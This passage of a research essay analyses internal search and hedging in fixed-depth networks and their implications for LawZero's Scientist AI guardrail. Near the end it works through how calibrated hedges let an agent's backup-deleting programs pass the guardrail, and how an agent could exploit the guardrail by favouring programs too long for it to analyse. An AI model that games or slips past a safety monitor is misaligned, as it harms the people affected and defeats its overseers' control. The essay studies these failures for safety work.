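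With little compute, the direct predictors did better, and their epiplexity rose as compute increased. Finzi and colleagues interpret this as the networks learning more rules about patterns and collisions. Above a certain amount of compute, the 16-stage model suddenly did better, and both the description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. The model had apparently replaced a large collection of pattern rules with a short rule applied many times. Models with two, four or eight stages never beat the direct predictors, because each stage still had to cover at least eight steps and the intermediate rows were an added burden.

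The result supports the premise that fitted computation can beat stored rules, and suggests that the change can be abrupt. But the winning models had extra serial steps, and their training targets included the intermediate rows. With more compute, the networks that had to answer directly seem to have learned more heuristics, the opposite of what claim (d) predicts. Simulation is also not search, since each row of cells has only one possible future and the model has no alternatives to compare. As with Rule 30, the account of what the networks learned is an interpretation of their losses.

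### How much search fits into one forward pass

If a game offers b moves in every position, there are b^k lines of play k moves long. With 30 moves per position, roughly typical of chess, that makes 900 lines for two moves ahead, 27,000 for three and 810,000 for four. An ordinary program can examine all of them one after another, however long that takes, but a fixed-depth network has to examine them in parallel or in the few successive stages that its layers allow.

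Suppose a network can use twelve layers to look ahead, and each layer can extend 64 lines by one move. This assumption is generous because it ignores the layers needed to evaluate the final positions and carry the results back to the first move.

| Moves considered in each position | Moves ahead the network can look | Lines examined at that depth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 |
| 5 | 3 | 125 |
| 3 | 5 | 243 |
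| 2 | 8 | 256 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |

If the network considers three moves in each position, for example, it follows 3, 9 and 27 lines in the first three layers. The 81 lines at the fourth move take two layers and the 243 at the fifth take four, for a total of nine layers. The sixth move would need another twelve. Doubling the number of layers to 24 adds only one move to every row of the table except the last, where the network follows a single line and can look 24 moves ahead.

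Full search is therefore out of reach in a game like chess, and the argument supports at most a search that is narrow, shallow or both. A narrow search also needs a way to choose which two or three moves to consider without much computation. Learned rules can do this, so a network that searches would probably still depend heavily on heuristics. Leela appears to look no more than about seven moves ahead, along one or two lines at a time, which would fit these limits on computation.

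The budget is much less tight when many lines lead to the same place. In a graph of 41 nodes with three links out of each, there are about 3.5 billion routes of 20 steps, but a network that merges sets of reachable nodes only has to track 41 nodes. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead in this way, which is two steps with three layers and 129 with ten.

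Their network uses the look-ahead to guide a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches a dead end and then backs up. Before each move, it checks which of the next nodes can reach the goal within the look-ahead distance and moves to the first one that can. It does not look for the shortest route, and the proof does not guarantee a faster search in the worst case. The network's width also has to grow with the number of nodes. In chess, the number of reachable positions grows exponentially with the number of moves, so merging cannot make full search feasible.

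### A hedge as the output of an unfinished search

A partial search can still reduce a network's loss if it runs out of layers before finding the answer. Suppose the answer is one of sixty equally likely candidates and the network can test thirty of them. Half the time it finds the right one and has zero loss. Otherwise, it has ruled out thirty and should spread its probability evenly over the rest, for a loss of log 30, or 3.40 nats. Its average loss is 1.70 nats, compared with 4.09 if it tests none.

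When a network spreads its probability evenly over thirty answers, we can't tell from that output alone whether it tested the other thirty or excluded them with a simple rule. So whether a network hedges or solves a question is not evidence of whether it is searching.

The example also shows how training could build up a search gradually. The first candidate that the network learns to test lowers its average loss by about 0.085 nats, and each additional one lowers it further. On a star graph, though, learning only part of a test doesn't help. With five branches, an even guess has a loss of 1.61 nats. Following one branch to its end and checking whether the end node is the target lowers the average loss to 1.11, but following it only most of the way leaves the loss at 1.61.

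### Whether gradient descent can find the procedure

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis tested this difficulty by training each network on star graphs with branches of a single length and giving it only the final answer. An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned graphs with branches three nodes long but failed at four. Adding depth, width or attention heads did not help. Among pretrained language models, Qwen2.5-7B also stopped at three, while Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five. Larger models handled additional branches much better than longer ones, as one would expect if training can reward breadth a little at a time.

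The networks usually learned in two stages. A network first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which gives the same accuracy as guessing. Then it either learned the whole procedure or never improved. The first stage looks like a hedge across the neighbours, though Xu, Jettkant and Ruis report accuracy, not probabilities.

A lack of depth did not cause the failures. Models trained on branches of up to five nodes could then solve graphs with branches of up to eight better than chance, although no model learned when trained directly on six, seven or eight. Models trained to write out the path back to the source learned to handle branches of twenty nodes within 20 training updates. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, handled branches of seven nodes with only examples in its prompt. Newer models may do better, since the ability to reason without writing the steps down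 has grown as pretraining has improved.

### Easy questions as a route to hard ones

Ordinary training data contains both easy and hard instances, and the easy ones can make a very large difference to learning. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* studies a task in which a network applies k reorderings given in its input, alternating with k fixed reorderings that it must learn from examples. The doubling trick shows that a few layers are enough for this task. But if every training example has the full length k, a broad class of learning methods that serves as a model of gradient descent needs either exponentially many examples in k or exponential running time in k.

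Adding shorter examples removes this barrier. The paper proves that gradient descent can then learn the task from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with k and the number of objects being reordered. Shorter examples help because an untrained layer attends equally to every position, so its output gives the layer above nothing useful to learn from. Examples with one pair of reorderings train the first layer. Examples with two pairs can then train the second layer, which combines results from the first, and so on. This works whether the network sees the easy examples first or all the lengths mixed together. In one experiment, a standard transformer learned to handle four pairs when trained on a mixture of examples with one, two and four pairs, but failed when trained only on examples with four.

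Tao and Barkeshli found a similar effect with pseudorandom generators. They got their best results on a modulus of 2^18 by starting with 1% of the training sequences drawn from a smaller modulus and reducing that share to zero. The mixture helped even when the network did not learn to predict the easier sequences. The networks grouped numbers by patterns in their binary digits in much the same way for small and large moduli, so what they learned on one was useful for the other.

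Changing what the network has to predict may also help. *Learning Compositional Functions* points out that its mixture of lengths is equivalent, on average, to asking for several intermediate results at once. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) argues that training a transformer to predict several tokens ahead produces a circuit that works backwards from the goal, and that ordinary next-token prediction cannot produce this circuit.

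These results make the argument for search more plausible in one respect. A network that already solves questions needing four steps has most of what it needs to solve those needing eight, so moving the boundary outward can help the network move it further. A network that had to learn an eight-step search all at once might never start learning it.

But most of the evidence concerns fixed procedures, not comparisons between candidates. Ma and Sojoudi give the clearest proof that gradient descent can learn a search. Their two-layer transformer learns depth-first search from examples and then applies it to unfamiliar graphs. It writes down each move, including every retreat from a dead end, and its training examples show these moves. The proof also assumes a first layer fixed in advance and carefully chosen training data, and it does not cover the deeper networks that look ahead within a forward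 pass.

Making the network larger does not seem to solve the problem by itself. When Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on larger and larger graphs, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero, even though the data included every level of difficulty. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, they found no clear relation between a network's size and how much training it needed to learn the task. Letting the networks write out their search made the task easier, but they still struggled on larger graphs.

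### Questions that search cannot help with

Search helps only if testing a candidate is easier than working out the answer, and if few enough candidates need testing. Group multiplication doesn't meet the first condition. The product of a list of elements of A5 has only sixty candidates, but checking one takes as much multiplication as finding the product. Training a network on longer lists therefore does not favour search, however much loss remains.

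Factoring fails the second condition. Checking a proposed factor takes a single division, but there are about two billion billion twenty-digit primes. Some methods are faster than trying every prime, but they also need long calculations. A network that has to factor a product of such primes in one forward pass will almost certainly do best to hedge.

Finzi and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that rearrange all strings of n bits. Suppose an efficient predictor is given the output and assigns the correct input an average probability of p. Sampling a guess from its forecast would then reverse the function with probability p. By assumption, no efficient method can reverse the function with more than a negligible chance of success, so the predictor's expected loss on the input must exceed any fixed multiple of log n for large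 enough n.

They also trained transformers on rows before and after eight steps of Rule 30. When the starting row came first, the networks reached the lowest possible loss. When the final row came first, so the networks had to work backwards, the loss stayed above that minimum at every row size tested. The input contained the information needed to reach the minimum, and a search through all the starting rows would have found it, but the networks kept hedging.

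## What follows for a predictor that is meant to have no goals?

The Scientist AI is meant to forecast well without having any preferences about what happens. It is a project of LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its designers need to know whether internal search in its central network could amount to pursuing a goal, and whether it is safe to act on the network's hedges.

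### How the Predictor answers a question

Bengio and colleagues call the network the Predictor. It takes a statement y and a context x, written in ordinary language, mathematics or code, and outputs a probability that y is true given x. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior

P(y | x, D)

where D is the training data. This is the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with many possible explanations of the world, favouring simple ones, and updating on everything in D.

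Before training, software labels most text as something that somebody said. For example, the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth accelerates upward enters the data as that society's claim. Only measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs count as facts. To explain why somebody made a claim, the system must also estimate whether the claim is true, so users can later ask what is true and not just what people would say.

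The Predictor can answer directly, in one forward pass, or with help from a second model, the Explainer. The Explainer proposes other statements that might matter, the Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true, and the system averages over the possibilities. Suppose the question is whether a pump will fail today, and the Explainer proposes "the filter is blocked". If the Predictor puts the chance of a blocked filter at 30%, and the chance of failure at 50% with a blocked filter and 1% with a clear one, the answer is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 16%.

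These statements can add serial steps, as a chain of thought does. If a list of A5 elements is too long to multiply in one pass, the Explainer could propose products for the first half, and the Predictor could then check them and multiply the rest.

The posterior is a demanding target because it is what an ideal reasoner would believe, and an ideal reasoner knows everything that follows from the data. It gives the correct product a probability of 1, so a calibrated network that spreads its probability evenly over sixty elements is still far from the target. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls this "computational uncertainty", because more computation would reduce it but more data would not. Bengio and colleagues count such answers as honest, since the network does not choose them for their effects.

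### Training without regard to consequences

A predictor could acquire goals if training rewarded it for the effects of its answers. For instance, if developers kept rewarding it for accurate forecasts after release, it could earn more reward by making the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that the training data stay fixed during each run, and that developers not reward, rank or select networks according to what happens when people use their answers. The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of announcing its own forecasts.

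They call this consequence-invariant training. Formally, if future outcomes are relabelled in a way that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a network and its relabelled counterpart alike.

The ideal posterior has a similar symmetry, which they illustrate with a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. Any probability of moving right between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes correct when the predictor announces it. Since left and right are interchangeable, a predictor with this symmetry must give the same probability to moving right at position −3 as to moving left at position 3. It therefore cannot steer the counter to position 5, which would require favoring a move right at both positions. It could still steer the counter to zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero in place.

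Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is hard to check from a network's behaviour. A network can also break the symmetry through ordinary errors, so they require the symmetry of the training process, not of every intermediate network.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The safety argument also includes a guardrail, which asks the Predictor how likely an answer or action is to cause a specified harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. They prove that

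chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group when randomly initialised networks are grouped by their loss. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a group. The proof only adds up the groups, so the argument depends on C and R being small.

They expect R to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Suppose a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would cause serious harm only if it misjudged 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of networks make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They expect C to be modest because nothing in training favors the harm.

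The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and Bengio and colleagues offer the chatbot figure only as an illustration. But hedging is a clear case where errors are not independent. A network that cannot analyse a certain kind of conversation may give all such conversations the same low probability of harm, making all 10,000 errors for one reason. Giving that low probability also lowers log-loss if harm is rare, so training could make this response much more common. The theorem would still hold, but C could be very large.

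Bengio and colleagues exclude "honest but uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or compute" from their safety argument. Hedges of this kind are honest mistakes, but they all err in the same direction, so they can add up to harm that nobody intended.

### Does searching imply having a goal?

The safety argument does not depend on ruling out search inside the network. Bengio and colleagues consider an inner optimiser, a goal-directed process hidden in the weights that gives plausible explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that it would either show up in the Explainer's statements or need a coordinated pattern of errors, and that their theorem covers such a pattern whatever the cause. In an appendix on capability without goal-directedness, they turn to the software around the network and propose putting any agency, such as deciding which databases to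 search, into code that people can audit.

The training target may even encourage internal search. To infer from wet grass whether it rained, a reasoner has to weigh rain against other causes, such as snow or a sprinkler. *Superintelligent Agents* proposes training a network to approximate this weighing, because listing every explanation at run time would take too long. A network that learned to consider a few explanations in parallel would be doing what it was trained to do.

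A network can search for the best explanation without having a goal. Even if the networks trained on Rule 30 did try every setting of the hidden cells, that procedure would not favour one future over another. Some alignment researchers call this kind of search mesa-induction, to distinguish it from mesa-optimisation.

In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account of the LawZero project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues support this view with a definition. They treat agency as a combination of intelligence, the range of actions available, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A classifier trained with log-loss is not goal-directed, but it would be if its training gave one class double weight. For an event that happens 10% of the time, doubling its weight would raise the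 forecast that minimizes the loss to about 18%.

On this account, even planning can be part of prediction. To forecast a strong chess player's next move, a network may have to search for good moves, but the goal it uses to evaluate them is the player's. It then outputs a probability.

However, the definition fits an ideal predictor better than a trained one. A trained network's learned rules for choosing which candidates to examine may be biased in ways that training hardly penalises. Leela's bias toward safe moves survived training even though it sometimes overrode a winning move. This shows that a network's internal criterion can differ from what its training rewarded, although the bias does not amount to a goal.

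The opposing argument is that a general search procedure can serve almost any goal. To predict chess players, burglars and diplomats, a network would need a search that can judge actions by many goals. The goal would then be one replaceable part, and changing it would redirect everything the search produced. *Risks from Learned Optimization* warns that a learned optimiser's objective may differ from the training objective. Researchers have also redirected a Sokoban agent that plans, altering its activations so that it took the longer of two routes.

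If the argument is right, coordinated errors may be less rare than they look. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the Scientist AI, Bengio (2025) uses Go to show how rare agentic predictors should be. If one move in a hundred is good and a win takes a hundred good moves, random play wins with probability 10^−200. But a Go program with a search procedure finds all its good moves using the same procedure and criterion, not by separate chance. A predictor with a general search and the wrong criterion could likewise make thousands of coordinated errors.

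The best reply is that Go programs play well because their training rewarded winning, and consequence-invariant training offers no comparable reward. A misdirected search would also make forecasts worse, which training penalises. For example, reporting a 0.1% chance of harm when the right figure is 5% adds about 0.15 nats to the expected loss on that question. But the penalty hardly affects training if such questions are rare, so Bengio and colleagues require safety questions to make up a minimum share of training.

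The network's fixed depth also helps, because in most settings one forward pass has room for only a narrow or shallow search. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, but it can still repeat the same error because it uses the same weights every time.

On balance, finding search inside a predictor would not be evidence that it has goals. But the finding would be a strong reason to learn how the search ranks candidates, and to test that ranking on the rare questions where a wrong criterion would barely increase the training loss.

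A search also leaves room for preferences when a question has more than one correct answer. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will read the answer, so either 10% or 90% would be correct if announced, and accuracy can't determine which to report. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to audited rules outside the network. Heitzig would have the system report a set of probabilities fixed by a mathematical rule, so that it has nothing to choose.

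### Leaving hard questions to explicit reasoning

Designers could avoid relying on internal search by letting the network hedge on hard questions and passing those questions to the Explainer. The search would then take place in statements that people can read. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the model proposing the statements need not be trustworthy, because the predictor judges each one. This approach works only if each statement is simple enough to judge in one forward pass. Otherwise the predictor will hedge on the statements too.

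The approach might also weaken the pressure toward internal search, since the system could lower its loss on hard questions by writing more steps. But if training still scores the direct answers, solving more questions in one pass will also lower the loss.

It also takes more computation. Averaging over 20 sets of ten statements, for example, takes at least 200 evaluations, while a direct answer takes one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio agreed that even a separate monitor as capable as the agent it watches would roughly double the computation needed. Sending every question to the Explainer would therefore be computationally demanding, and sending only the hard ones requires recognising them, which is sometimes as hard as solving them.

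Looking for spread-out answers is not a reliable way to detect hedging. When the possible answers are equally likely, a hedge has high entropy and is easy to spot. For a rare event, the best hedge is a low probability, which looks like confidence. A forecast of 0.5% has an entropy of only 0.03 nats, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for a yes-or-no question. The network gives the same output whether it has examined a case carefully and found a small risk or could not examine it at all.

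### A calibrated guardrail that blocks nothing

Suppose a guardrail blocks any action that its network gives more than a 1% chance of causing harm. An AI agent tries to run 10,000 programs, 50 of which would delete a company's backups. The text of each program determines what it will do, but working that out takes more steps than the network has layers. The network has learned that 0.5% of programs like these are harmful, so it gives each one a probability of 0.5%. These estimates are perfectly calibrated, but they are all below 1%, so the guardrail lets all 10,000 programs run, including the 50 that delete the backups.

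| How the guardrail handles the programs | Harmful programs that run | Harmless programs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges at 0.5%, blocks above 1% | 50 | 0 |
| Hedges at 0.5%, blocks above 0.4% | 0 | 9,950 |
| Reasons explicitly about every program | 5 | 199 |

(The last row assumes that explicit reasoning catches 90% of the harmful programs and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones.)

Lowering the threshold only changes whether all of the programs run or none do, and does not help the guardrail tell them apart. Explicit reasoning prevents 45 harms in 10,000 programs, so, ignoring false alarms, it is worth using when it costs less per program than 0.45% of the damage from one harmful program.

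The first guardrail is arguably doing what its designers asked, since each program's risk is below 1% by the network's best estimate. But after 200 such programs, the chance that at least one was harmful is 63%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that acceptable individual risks can combine into an unacceptable total, and suggest a risk budget for the whole deployment as one remedy. A budget would limit how many harmful programs run, but it would not identify them.

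Their own guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, in log-odds, but the same problem remains. If the network's base rates are 0.5% with a program and 0.1% without it, the log-odds increase by 1.61 for every program, so a threshold of 1 blocks them all and a threshold of 2 blocks none.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that when the system is unsure it will hedge, moving its predictions away from 0 and 1, "which means probably the request will be rejected". Doubt about how to interpret a safety rule can have this effect by raising a low estimate. If two interpretations are equally plausible, and an action has a 20% chance of causing harm under one and none under the other, the average is 10%, well above the threshold for rejection. But when the network can't do the calculation, its best forecast is the base rate, which may be below the threshold for rare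 harms, so a calibrated hedge can let a harmful request through.

This guardrail fails a stricter standard from Bengio and colleagues, called epistemic caution. At a level of 2%, a Predictor fails if it gives a probability below 1% to something the posterior puts above 2%. The posterior for each of the 50 harmful programs is close to 100%, so each is a failure. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training, assuming the Predictor converges to the posterior. A network's direct answers cannot converge on questions that need more steps than its layers allow, however long training lasts.

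Asking about the probability itself does not solve the problem. In the talk, Bengio suggests replacing a question about an uncertain harm with a yes-or-no question about whether its posterior probability is in a certain range. The posterior probability of harm is below 1% for 9,950 of the 10,000 programs. If a calibrated network can't tell the programs apart, it will therefore assign 99.5% confidence to "yes" when asked whether any given program is below 1%. If the guardrail accepts 99% confidence, it again lets every program run.

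The guardrail needs a separate estimate of whether the network has analysed the case successfully. *Superintelligent Agents* recommends confidence intervals and a stricter threshold when they are wide, but an interval has to cover more than 99.5% of cases to include the harmful programs here. The system could also compare direct answers with explained ones on a sample of each kind of question. Where the two often differ, it would stop using direct answers and either reason explicitly or refuse. This could work even when the network cannot identify the individual hard cases, but it would require extra reasoning on many easy ones.

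The base rate may also change once an agent learns what the guardrail lets through. If the agent favours programs too long for the guardrail to analyse, and 5% of them are harmful, a guardrail that still estimates a 0.5% chance of harm for each will pass 500 harmful programs in 10,000. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a separately trained agent could exploit a guardrail's errors in this way. The proposed solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together as one network, and to avoid optimising the agent in areas where the guardrail is uncertain. Avoiding those areas again requires the guardrail to recognise the cases it cannot analyse.
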